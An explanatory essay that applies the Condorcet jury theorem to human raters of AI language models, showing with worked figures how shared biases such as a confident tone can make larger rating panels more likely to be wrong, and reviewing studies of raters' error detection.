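# When AI raters lean the wrong way: biased human judgments and the Condorcet jury theorem

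## Why many raters are expected to be right, and when the theorem reverses

Developers of AI language models rely on people, called raters, to judge the models' answers. Raters are either paid annotators who follow written guidelines or ordinary users who give feedback. Their judgments shape how a model behaves after training and how it ranks against its competitors. Raters make mistakes, but part of the case for using many of them is that fallible people who vote together may be right more often than any one of them alone. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, supports the idea only when raters are right more than half the time. If they are wrong more than half the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

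### How ratings reach a model

Much of the data comes from preference comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For a factual question or a piece of code, a developer may instead show the rater a single answer and ask whether it is correct. Users of chat products also rate replies by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They usually don't give a reason, so the developer cannot tell whether a user was rating the content or the tone.

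A language model produces too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human ratings to score the answers instead. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They then use the scores to train the language model, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to produce answers that, judging by the ratings, people will like. Often only one rater or a handful sees a given pair of answers, so the pooling of opinion happens inside the reward model, across many similar pairs.

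Votes also determine public rankings. A website shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and uses the votes to rank the models by a method close to the one that rates chess players. These votes have influence even if nobody trains on them, because customers and developers read the rankings.

### The theorem and its conditions

Condorcet published his result in the *Essai*, a treatise on majority decisions. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, counts it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the result was largely forgotten after Condorcet's death until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Scholars now use the term "jury theorem" for any result that relates the chance of a correct majority to the number and competence of the voters.

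*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the modern statement of the theorem and its conditions. There are two options, and one of them is correct. Every voter picks the correct one with the same probability, p. The votes are independent, so one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether another voter made it too. The group adopts the option with more votes. The paper also assumes that each option is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one, though the formula below does not depend on this. The probability p is the voter's competence, a term used in the same sense in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984). Real raters differ in competence and share sources of error, which makes the analysis more complicated but does not remove the reversal.

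All of this requires a correct option that is independent of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, treat that as the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The assumption is harmless when raters judge whether a program runs, but doubtful when they judge which of two poems is lovelier. Researchers who test raters therefore need a gold label, a verdict taken as correct and fixed independently of the raters under test. For cases without a correct answer, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, mention a substitute, which is to count as correct whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. That suits an opinion poll, but for AI raters it would mean that a bias most people share counts as correct by definition, and a majority could err only because the sample was too small.

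### The formula and its mirror image

Take an odd number n of raters, so that ties cannot happen, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest majority. The chance that the majority is correct is

Pₙ(p) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = m, m + 1, …, n.

Here k is the number of raters who vote correctly. The factor pᵏ is the chance that k particular raters are all right, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that the other n − k are all wrong. These chances can be multiplied because the votes are independent. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n raters are right. The sum starts at m because with fewer correct votes the wrong option wins.

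Suppose three raters each have competence 0.6. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain over a single rater's 0.6.

The result for competence 0.4 follows without a fresh calculation. With n odd, one side must win, so the majority is either correct or wrong. Each rater votes for the wrong option with probability 1 − p. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore the same formula with 1 − p in place of p, which gives

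Pₙ(p) = 1 − Pₙ(1 − p).

Raters with competence 0.4 pick the wrong answer as often as raters with competence 0.6 pick the right one, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the first group by as much as it makes the majority more likely to be right in the second.

| Number of raters | Chance of a correct majority, p = 0.6 | Chance of a correct majority, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
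| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

In the right-hand column, the best panel is a single rater. Accuracy changes much faster with panel size when competence is further from one half. Grofman and colleagues note that a group of thirteen with competence 0.8 is right more than 99 times in 100. By the mirror result, a group of thirteen with competence 0.2 would be right less than once in 100.

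Adding raters two at a time shows why the figures move steadily in one direction. A pair of newcomers can change the verdict only when the existing vote was as close as it could be. If the correct option was one vote behind, two correct newcomers rescue it. If it was one vote ahead, two mistaken newcomers overturn it. Subtract the chance of an overturning from the chance of a rescue, and the recursion formula in Grofman and colleagues simplifies to

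Pₙ₊₂(p) − Pₙ(p) = (2p − 1) · C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ.

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, everything to the right of the first bracket is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of 2p − 1. Each added pair of raters makes the majority more accurate if p is above one half and less accurate if p is below it. At exactly one half, adding raters changes nothing, and a thousand raters do no better than a coin flip. Going from one rater to three at p = 0.4 changes the majority's accuracy by −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048, which is the fall from 0.400 to 0.352 in the table.

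The result for large groups follows from the law of large numbers, under which the share of successes in many independent trials settles near the probability of success in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches the proof for competent voters. As the group grows, the share of correct votes converges on p, the probability that each voter is correct, so if p is above one half, the chance that a majority is correct approaches 1. If p is 0.4, the share converges on 40 per cent and the chance of a correct majority approaches zero.

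The standard deviation of the correct share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For competence 0.4, this is about 15 percentage points with 11 raters, 5 points with 101, and 1.5 points with 1,001. Eleven raters therefore reach the right verdict by chance quite often, but with 1,001 raters a correct majority would be more than six standard deviations above the expected share of 40%. More votes give a more exact measure of the raters' leaning, which here is towards the wrong answer.

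### What Condorcet said about large assemblies

Condorcet himself wrote that "a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men" (quoted in English translation in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989, *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*). He expected the members of such an assembly to combine great ignorance with many prejudices, so that each voter's chance of being right would be below one half on a great number of questions. He concluded that a larger assembly ran a larger risk of deciding those questions wrongly.

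Condorcet also asked how anyone could do worse than chance. He attributed a voter's lean towards the wrong answer to "the prejudices to which this voter is subject". Ignorance alone can't explain it, because a voter who knows nothing and guesses is right half the time.

His remark about assemblies combines a mathematical result, shown in the falling column of the table, with a guess that larger bodies have less competent members. Estlund and colleagues point out that this guess is not a logical truth and rests on the assumption that a restricted electorate is better educated than an extended one. If the guess is right, enlarging a group makes a majority of competent voters more reliable but also lowers the voters' competence. A developer who replaces a dozen specialists with ten thousand users of an app may face the same tradeoff. How much competence is lost depends on the question, since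 users can know better than any specialist whether a reply helped them but are much worse at judging whether its chemistry was sound.

Condorcet proposed two solutions. One was to confine popular votes to matters of security, liberty and property, on which he thought direct personal interest could enlighten everyone. The other was to have the large assembly only elect a smaller, more enlightened one, which would decide everything else. Estlund and colleagues object that people may elect representatives who share their prejudices.

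Condorcet did not try to measure how competent actual voters were. Urken reports that throughout the *Essai*, Condorcet treated the competence of the decision makers as the most important factor in a voting process, but avoided designing experiments because they might embarrass members of the bodies concerned. Researchers who check AI raters against gold labels can estimate the competence that Condorcet left as a variable.

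### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or hitting the wrong button, are as likely to favour one answer as the other, so over many raters they largely cancel. The classic demonstration comes from a cattle fair in 1906, where visitors guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox and the statistician Francis Galton collected the guesses. Guesses that were too high offset those that were too low, and the middle guess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fell within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

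The errors offset each other only if they have no common direction. For averages of estimates, the encyclopedia entry calls this unbiasedness condition both essential and suspicious. If something about the ox had led people to guess fifty pounds too high on average, more guesses would have brought the average closer to a figure fifty pounds too high. A systematic bias is an error that pushes most raters the same way, so adding up their votes doesn't remove it.

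When raters vote rather than give estimates, a bias can do little damage. In a simple model, the correct answer has an advantage d that raters can perceive, and some irrelevant feature of the wrong answer pulls all of them toward it with strength b. Each rater also has a private random error e, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The rater votes correctly when d − b + e is greater than zero, so competence is above one half if d is larger than b and below one half if d is smaller.

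Let e follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and let d be 0.5. With no bias, competence is 0.69. A pull of 0.25 lowers it to 0.60, but a majority of 101 such raters is still right about 98 times in 100. A pull of 0.75 lowers competence to 0.40, and a majority of 101 such raters is then right about 2 times in 100. Both pulls are systematic biases, but only the stronger one reverses the theorem.

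The model also supports Condorcet's point about prejudice. Random error can bring a competent rater down towards one half, but never below it. Once the bias outweighs the evidence, more careful raters are less competent. With b at 0.75, halving the random error lowers competence from 0.40 to 0.31. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a courtroom case with the same structure, in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in the security footage. Jurors who study the footage convict, and a juror gets the verdict right only rarely, for instance by not paying attention to the misleading evidence. A question like this is called a misleading question, meaning that average competence (the mean of competence over the raters) is below one half.

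The argument that such incompetence cannot last has limited force for raters. It relies on Dietrich and Spiekermann's observation that a voter who discovers he is usually wrong can normally become competent by reversing all his judgments. Raters would first have to find out that they were usually wrong, and few ever see a gold label. They are also likely to be wrong only on certain questions and right on most others, so reversing every judgment would introduce more errors than it corrected. The jurors in the murder trial, for example, may have an excellent record and see no sign in the courtroom that they are wrong about this defendant.

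Evidence that raters favour some feature does not settle whether their majority goes wrong, because a bias can leave competence well above one half. Suppose raters make 100 comparisons in which only one answer contains a worked example, and they choose that answer 65 times. According to gold labels, it is correct in 60 of the comparisons and wrong in 40. If the 65 choices consist of 54 from the 60 and 11 from the 40, raters chose correctly in 29 of the 40 cases where the example accompanied the wrong answer. Assuming those cases are alike, competence on each is about 0.73. If the 65 choices instead consist of 41 from the 60 and 24 from the 40, competence on the 40 is 0.40, and every additional rater makes the wrong verdict more likely. Raters favour worked examples equally often in both situations, so for each favoured feature a researcher has to look at the comparisons where it accompanied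 the wrong answer and check whether raters chose that answer more than half the time.

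## What "average competence below one half" means

Condorcet's formula gives every rater the same chance of being right. Real raters differ. One has a chemistry degree, another is tired, and a third always picks the longer answer. Average competence is the mean of their individual chances of being right, and in a large panel it determines whether the majority is right. Researchers have to calculate it separately for each question, because the average over a whole set of questions can be high even when the majority is wrong on many of them.

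### Raters of unequal competence

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gave each voter a separate probability of being right but still assumed that votes are independent. They proved that, as the panel grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 if average competence is above one half and 0 if it is below. The spread of competence around the average makes no difference in the limit. Suppose a quarter of a large panel are experts with competence 0.95 and everyone else has competence 0.30. Each expert has only one vote, like everyone else, so the average competence is 0.46, about 46 per cent of the votes are correct, and the majority is wrong.

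If average competence is exactly one half, a panel of equally competent raters is right half the time. Owen and colleagues found that large panels of unequal raters with the same average can be right from 39 to 61 per cent of the time, and that this range remains however many raters are added. The top of the range comes from panels in which just under half of the n raters have competence 0 and each of the others has competence n/(n + 1). The majority is then correct only if all (n + 1)/2 of the others are right. The probability of this is n/(n + 1) raised to the power (n + 1)/2, which approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as n grows.

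A small panel can similarly do better than its average. Take three raters with competences of 0.74, 0.74 and 0, which average 0.49. The last rater is always wrong, so the majority is right only when both of the others are, which has probability 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55. Such a rater is plausible, since someone who always picks the longer answer has competence 0 whenever the wrong answer is longer. Owen and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52 but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time.

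A majority can still be right more often than not when average competence is below one half, but only if the average exceeds about 0.471 in a panel of three or about 0.498 in a panel of 101.

A panel's accuracy also depends on how the developer picks raters. If each rater is drawn at random from a large pool, the chance that the next vote is correct is the pool's average competence on that question, and the formula for equal raters applies with that average as p. Suppose two thirds of the pool have competence 0.74 and one third have competence 0. A random panel of three is then right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a panel that always has two of the better raters and one of the others. About a quarter of the random panels contain two or three raters who are always wrong, so they never reach the correct verdict. With random assignment, if average competence is below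 one half, enlarging the panel is always harmful.

A majority can also get worse as it grows when a developer starts with the best raters and works down a list. If a rater with competence 0.9 gains two colleagues with competence 0.6, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, although all three are better than a coin. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which discusses the theorem's use in AI, also warns that majorities no longer improve steadily with size once competence varies. A decline in accuracy as the majority grows is therefore not enough to show that a question is misleading.

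### Averages over many questions

Researchers can easily calculate how often raters are right across a set of test questions, but this pooled average does not show how often the majority of a large panel would be right. Suppose raters have competence 0.45 on 60 per cent of questions and 0.95 on the other 40 per cent. The pooled average is 0.65, but the majority of a huge panel is right on only 40 per cent of the questions. If competence is instead 0.55 on 60 per cent of questions and 0.10 on the rest, the pooled average is 0.37, but the majority is right on 60 per cent.

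| Number of raters | Majority accuracy when the pooled average is 0.65 | Majority accuracy when the pooled average is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 101 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1,001 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In a large enough panel, accuracy depends only on whether competence on each question is above or below one half, so 0.95 helps no more than 0.51, and 0.10 hurts no more than 0.49. This effect is hard to see in small panels. When the pooled average is 0.65, adding two raters to a single rater slightly raises accuracy, from 0.650 to 0.652, because the gain on the easy questions outweighs the loss on the misleading ones.

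The pooled average competence, μ, limits how accurate a very large panel can be. Accuracy is lowest, at about 2μ − 1 (or 0 if μ is below one half), when competence is just under one half on the misleading questions and 1 on all the others. It is highest, at about 2μ (or 1 if μ is above one half), when competence is 0 on the misleading questions and just over one half on the others. A pooled average of 0.65 therefore allows a large-panel accuracy anywhere from about 30 per cent to 100 per cent, and a pooled average of 0.37 allows anything from 0 to about 74 per cent.

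Researchers need many votes on a question to find out whether it is misleading. Near one half, the standard error of the measured share of correct votes is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so it takes about 400 votes to tell a competence of 0.45 from 0.50 by two standard errors. When each comparison has only a handful of votes, the practical alternative is to group similar comparisons, such as all those in which the wrong answer was longer. If the group's true average is below one half, at least some of its questions are misleading, though not necessarily most. A group with an average above one half can still contain misleading questions.

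### Shared cues and dependent votes

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that voters usually are not independent, even if they work alone and never see one another's choices. They imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. Weather that gave them all headaches would also correlate their errors. Two AI raters who have never met are in a similar situation when they read the same answer, with its confident tone and tidy formatting.

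Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the effect with two equally common kinds of problem. Each voter has competence 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, so is right 74 per cent of the time overall. A second voter is right with probability 0.82 if the first was right, because the problem was probably easy, but with probability 0.50 if the first was wrong, because the problem was almost certainly difficult. A majority of 101 voters is right about 71 per cent of the time, less often than a single voter, and the figure falls towards 50 per cent as the group grows. Putting 0.74 into Condorcet's formula would instead predict that the majority of 101 is almost always right.

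As a remedy, Dietrich and Spiekermann propose holding the common causes fixed. They define the problem as the correct answer together with everything that influences more than one voter, including shared evidence, theories and surroundings. For a preference comparison, that would cover the prompt, both answers, the guidelines and the page layout. Once all this is fixed, raters differ only for individual reasons, such as a lapse of attention or private knowledge, and one rater's mistake no longer helps predict another's.

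Competence must then refer to one problem at a time. This creates what Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if the definition of the problem includes many circumstances, but competence above one half is plausible only if the definition includes few. For example, the jurors misled by security footage may be right in most trials but not in most trials with similar footage.

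Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore require only that voters' competence tend to exceed one half, not that it do so on every problem. This means that a competence of 0.55 must be at least as common as 0.45, 0.9 at least as common as 0.1, and so on. Under that condition, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. If advisers face easy problems 80 per cent of the time and misleading ones 20 per cent, a huge group is right 80 per cent of the time. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the result to estimates, such as the weight of an ox, and also conclude that misleading situations keep even large groups fallible.

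Large-panel accuracy approaches this same figure even when competence does not tend to exceed one half, but larger groups may then do worse than smaller ones. They did worse in the example with a pooled average of 0.65, where a competence of 0.45 was common and 0.55 never occurred. For AI raters, large-panel accuracy depends heavily on how often wrong answers have the features the raters favor.

Holding the problem fixed does not help if raters copy one another. The encyclopedia entry describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability (1 − c)p, so the majority of a large group goes wrong if c is above 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.8, that threshold is 37.5 per cent.

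A feature of the answers, such as their formatting, can have the same effect as a leader. If more than 37.5 per cent of raters choose the better-formatted answer and the rest have competence 0.8, the majority in a large group goes wrong whenever the better-formatted answer is the wrong one. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) similarly groups opinion leaders with advertising campaigns, because many voters respond to the same message and their votes move together.

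### When style outweighs truth

Many raters probably respond to both content and style. The simple model of a bias competing with evidence, in which the random error followed a normal distribution, has a close relative that is easier to calculate with:

competence = σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here a is how strongly the evidence pulls the rater toward the correct answer, and b is how strongly the wrong answer's style pulls the rater toward that answer. The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. As in the earlier model, competence is below one half exactly when the bias is the stronger pull, which here means b exceeds a. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.1, competence is σ(0.8 − 1.1) = σ(−0.3), or about 0.43.

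When the correct answer has the attractive style, both pulls favor it, and the same raters have a competence of σ(1.9), or 0.87. If the correct answer has that style on half the questions and the wrong answer has it on the other half, average competence across all the questions is 0.65, but a huge panel is right on only half of them.

A researcher who has measured both accuracies can use them to calculate the pulls of truth and style. The log odds of a correct choice are 1.9 when style favours the correct answer and −0.3 when it favours the wrong one. The pull of truth is half the sum of these figures, 0.8, and the pull of style is half their difference, 1.1. This works only if style pulls equally hard whichever answer it favours, and if the two groups of questions are otherwise alike.

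The model also suggests why a bias might do damage mainly on hard questions. Evidence is harder to see on those questions, so a falls, but a pleasant layout is just as easy to see, so b stays the same. With b fixed at 1.1, competence is 0.71 when a is 2, 0.43 when a is 0.8, and 0.29 when a is 0.2. A test on easy questions could therefore find that raters favor style but produce no wrong majorities, and the same raters could still fail on harder questions.

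### Why raters do not simply toss a coin

A rater with competence 0.43 would do better on two-way questions by tossing a coin, which gives the right answer half the time. So it may seem that no one needs to do worse than chance.

Raters who are usually wrong would do better to flip a coin or reverse their judgments, but they seldom find out that they are usually wrong. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *Unweighted Condorcet Jury Theorem and Miracle of Aggregation Do Not Hold*, adds that experiments on how well people judge their own knowledge usually find overconfidence, and that a voter who did learn the truth might find other reasons to keep voting the same way. A rater drawn to a polished wrong answer does not feel that he is guessing, because the answer looks better to him.

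Even a rater who knew his overall accuracy exactly would have no reason to toss a coin instead of judging. For the raters whose pooled average is 0.65, tossing a coin on every question would lower each one's accuracy from 65 per cent to 50. Yet a huge panel of these raters is right on only 40 per cent of questions, so a single coin would do better than the panel. A coin would help the raters only on the misleading questions, and they can't tell which those are.

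### Caplan's voters and their critics

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) argues that errors of this kind are common in real electorates. He begins with an argument called the miracle of aggregation. Suppose 99 per cent of voters know nothing and choose at random, while 1 per cent are well informed. The random votes split evenly, so the informed voters decide the election. Caplan accepts the arithmetic but denies that the errors are random, and a very small bias is enough to change the result. If the uninformed voters choose the better option 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, that option gets about 49.5 per cent of all votes even if every informed voter supports it, and in a large electorate it loses.

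According to Caplan, people underrate markets and the benefits of dealing with foreigners, equate prosperity with employment instead of production, and think the economy is in worse shape than it is. He does not think ignorance can explain this, since ignorant people should be undecided rather than confident and angry when contradicted. He argues instead that some false beliefs are pleasant to hold and that an individual voter loses almost nothing by holding them. In his example, a mistaken policy would cost each citizen $1,000, but a single vote has only a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, so a voter who indulges the mistake loses an expected $1. If most voters indulge it, everyone loses the full $1,000.

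This would also explain why voters don't decide by flipping a coin, since they would have to give up a belief they enjoy and would gain almost nothing. An AI rater's single vote may likewise have little effect on the model. But few raters are attached to a wrong answer about chemistry, so Caplan's explanation fits a bias toward answers that flatter or agree with the rater better than it fits a bias toward long answers.

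Caplan's survey figures are weaker evidence against two-way votes than they first appear. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), his short essay in Cato Unbound, reports that 41 per cent of Americans in one survey believed that foreign aid was one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget. In another, 47 per cent of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80 per cent of economists called it no reason at all.

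These errors are large and lean one way, but neither figure is above one half. Since 59 per cent did not put foreign aid in the top two, a yes-or-no vote on that question would probably have come out right. Caplan's argument does not require the majority to be wrong, because many of his examples concern matters of degree, such as how much protection from imports to adopt. Politicians then aim for the voter in the middle, and even a small shared bias moves that voter. In a choice between two answers, a bias changes the result only if it pushes the wrong answer above half the votes.

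Critics have mostly objected to Caplan's standard of truth. He treats the consensus of economists as the best guide on questions that reference works can't settle. A reviewer quoted by Econlib (2007) says that the book "eats its own tail", because the consensus among economists is that voters are rational. The Econlib writer adds that a case should rest on logic and evidence, not on how many people with a particular credential agree. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in Cato Unbound's *Caplan’s Republic* (2006), treats the charge against voters as a restatement of Plato's case against democracy.

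Caplan partly answers this objection. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the gap between economists and the public only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little. He also observes that economists take biased beliefs for granted when they teach, though they leave them out of their research. Still, a consensus can be wrong, and the same objection applies to any test of AI raters whose gold labels are only expert opinion. The objection is much weaker when the label comes from running a program or checking a sum.

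### How likely the competence condition is to hold

Romaniega Sancho also asks how likely a group is to satisfy the jury theorem when there is no evidence about its members. The model draws each voter's competence separately from a distribution between 0 and 1. If the distribution has a mean of one half, favouring neither competence nor incompetence, there is zero probability that majority accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If the mean is even slightly above one half, that probability is one.

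As the number of voters n grows, the majority becomes certain to be right only if the voters' total excess over one half, Σ(pᵢ − ½), outgrows the random scatter in their votes, which increases like the square root of n. If the mean competence is one half, the total excess is a sum of random ups and downs that also grows like the square root of n, so it does not outgrow the scatter. If the mean is ½ + b, where b is positive, the total excess grows like b times n and eventually far exceeds the scatter. Including a fixed share of perfectly informed voters does not help when the mean is one half, because voters below one half must offset them.

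A probability of zero here means only that nobody can count on the majority being almost certainly right without evidence that voters are competent. Romaniega Sancho reads the result this way before proposing weighted votes. It does not mean that the majority is wrong. If competences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a large panel is as likely to have an accuracy above one half as below it, and about two thirds of such panels have an accuracy between 0.24 and 0.76.

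The answer flips as soon as the mean moves off one half, so the argument cannot show whether any actual group of raters is competent. It also assumes that votes are independent, which Romaniega Sancho acknowledges is an important limitation, and that each voter's competence is drawn separately, which rules out any cue that raises or lowers everyone's competence together. Romaniega Sancho also mentions the opposite extreme, in which all voters share one competence and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The theorem's conclusion then holds with probability one half. Raters who read the same two answers are probably closer to that extreme. For them, the chance that the majority of a large group is right is the share of questions on which their common competence exceeds one half, and measuring that share requires testing them against gold labels.

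## Confident answers: raters miss more errors when the tone is assertive

A rater who cannot check the chemistry in an answer can still notice how confident it sounds, and all raters share that cue. Psychologists measured the effect of confidence on listeners long before people rated chatbots, and researchers have since found it in judgments of AI answers. Few of these experiments compare right and wrong answers in a way that shows whether raters' competence fell below one half.

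### Why people trust a confident speaker

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the third, confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

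The assumption has some basis in how language models write. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time when they contained a hedge (a phrase expressing doubt, such as "I'm not sure") and 40 per cent of the time when they did not. Suppose raters compare random pairs of hedged and unhedged answers with these error rates, and exactly one answer in each pair is correct. Raters who always chose the unhedged answer would be right about 73 per cent of the time, but they would all be wrong on the same remaining 27 per cent. Raters who relied on hedges to spot errors would also miss most of them, since 75 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge.

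People abandon the heuristic if they learn that a confident speaker was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw a fictional adviser's estimate, and revised their guesses. When they found out after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, they rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible. Without that feedback, they moved 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60 per cent of the way towards an unconfident one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

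A third group could buy feedback with lottery tickets. Out of five opportunities, they bought it 0.63 times on average when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was not, so confidence also discouraged checking. AI raters seldom see a gold label, so most of them are like the group without feedback. Some people may be less susceptible. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, though this difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

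### Error detection in assertive text

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects raters' judgments of AI answers. The language models they used are long out of date, but the raters' task is still common.

Hosking and colleagues first examined what an overall quality score measures. They collected 900 outputs, mostly from four models, in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers (paid raters recruited online) checked each output for ten types of error. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered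 it much less. This may be partly because crowdworkers disagreed more about factual errors than about refusals, and noisy labels make any relationship with the score look weaker.

Raters also had trouble separating factual accuracy from their general impression. They reported more factual errors when Hosking and colleagues showed them an output written for a different prompt, even though the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

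For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. Some told the model to write with authority, as if it knew the subject well, while others told it to be cautious, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Five models produced 1,500 outputs, and the researchers collected 7,200 annotations of them, including quality checks. Separate groups rated quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions could change how many errors the models made, the three researchers annotated 300 examples for each error type and used their own verdicts as the expert standard.

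| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The crowdworkers' verdict on each output is the most common of four annotations.

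Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors under every instruction. Their rate was 22 percentage points below the authors' for assertive text and 5 points below for cautious text. Compared with no instruction, the assertive instruction led the authors to report errors more often and crowdworkers to report them less often. Misstatements of the request followed the same pattern. But crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex text as in simple text.

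Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, at a median rate above £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for several types of error. A confident tone probably matters more when raters have so little time to look anything up.

Assertiveness also had a strong linear correlation with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may perceive good answers as more assertive, so the correlation does not show that assertiveness raised the scores. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause because the researchers chose them. Assertive outputs scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and cautious outputs scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, and cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims that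 could be wrong.

The study compares error rates, and raters never chose between a right answer and a wrong one, so the results don't show how often a confident wrong answer would win a preference comparison. The table does suggest that crowdworkers missed most errors. Even if they never marked a sound output as wrong, the rates of 2.2 and 24.6 per cent for assertive text mean that they caught only about 9 per cent of its factual errors. They caught at most 21 per cent in text written with no instruction and 57 per cent in cautious text.

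These ratios are rough, since the authors' 300 examples come to about 60 per instruction and their 24.6 per cent represents only about fifteen outputs. The authors also knew what they expected to find and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They may have counted loose statements as errors where a crowdworker reasonably did not. The study is good evidence that competence falls as text becomes more assertive, but it does not establish that competence fell below one half.

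### Experiments on accepting wrong AI answers

More recent experiments vary how an AI system expresses certainty and measure whether people believe its answers. UC Irvine (2025) describes one in which people had more confidence in answers worded as "somewhat sure" than in those worded as "not sure", and most in those worded as "sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, even when they were no more accurate.

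Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's answer. Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 65 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese. Since they never saw the answers, the study measures their reliance, not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Relying on a confident answer may be sensible on average. In a separate test, about 15 per cent of strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, were wrong. But people who rely on 65 per cent of such answers without checking will still accept most of the wrong ones.

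Two other studies examine how people respond to wrong AI answers, though neither isolates the effect of tone. In a small think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers matched ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. That would put competence at about 0.31, but tossing a coin would produce at least nine wrong answers about 13 per cent of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped saying "I don't know". In the experiments without payment for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI, but got fewer right and felt more confident. Wrong advice can therefore lead people who would have abstained to vote for a wrong answer.

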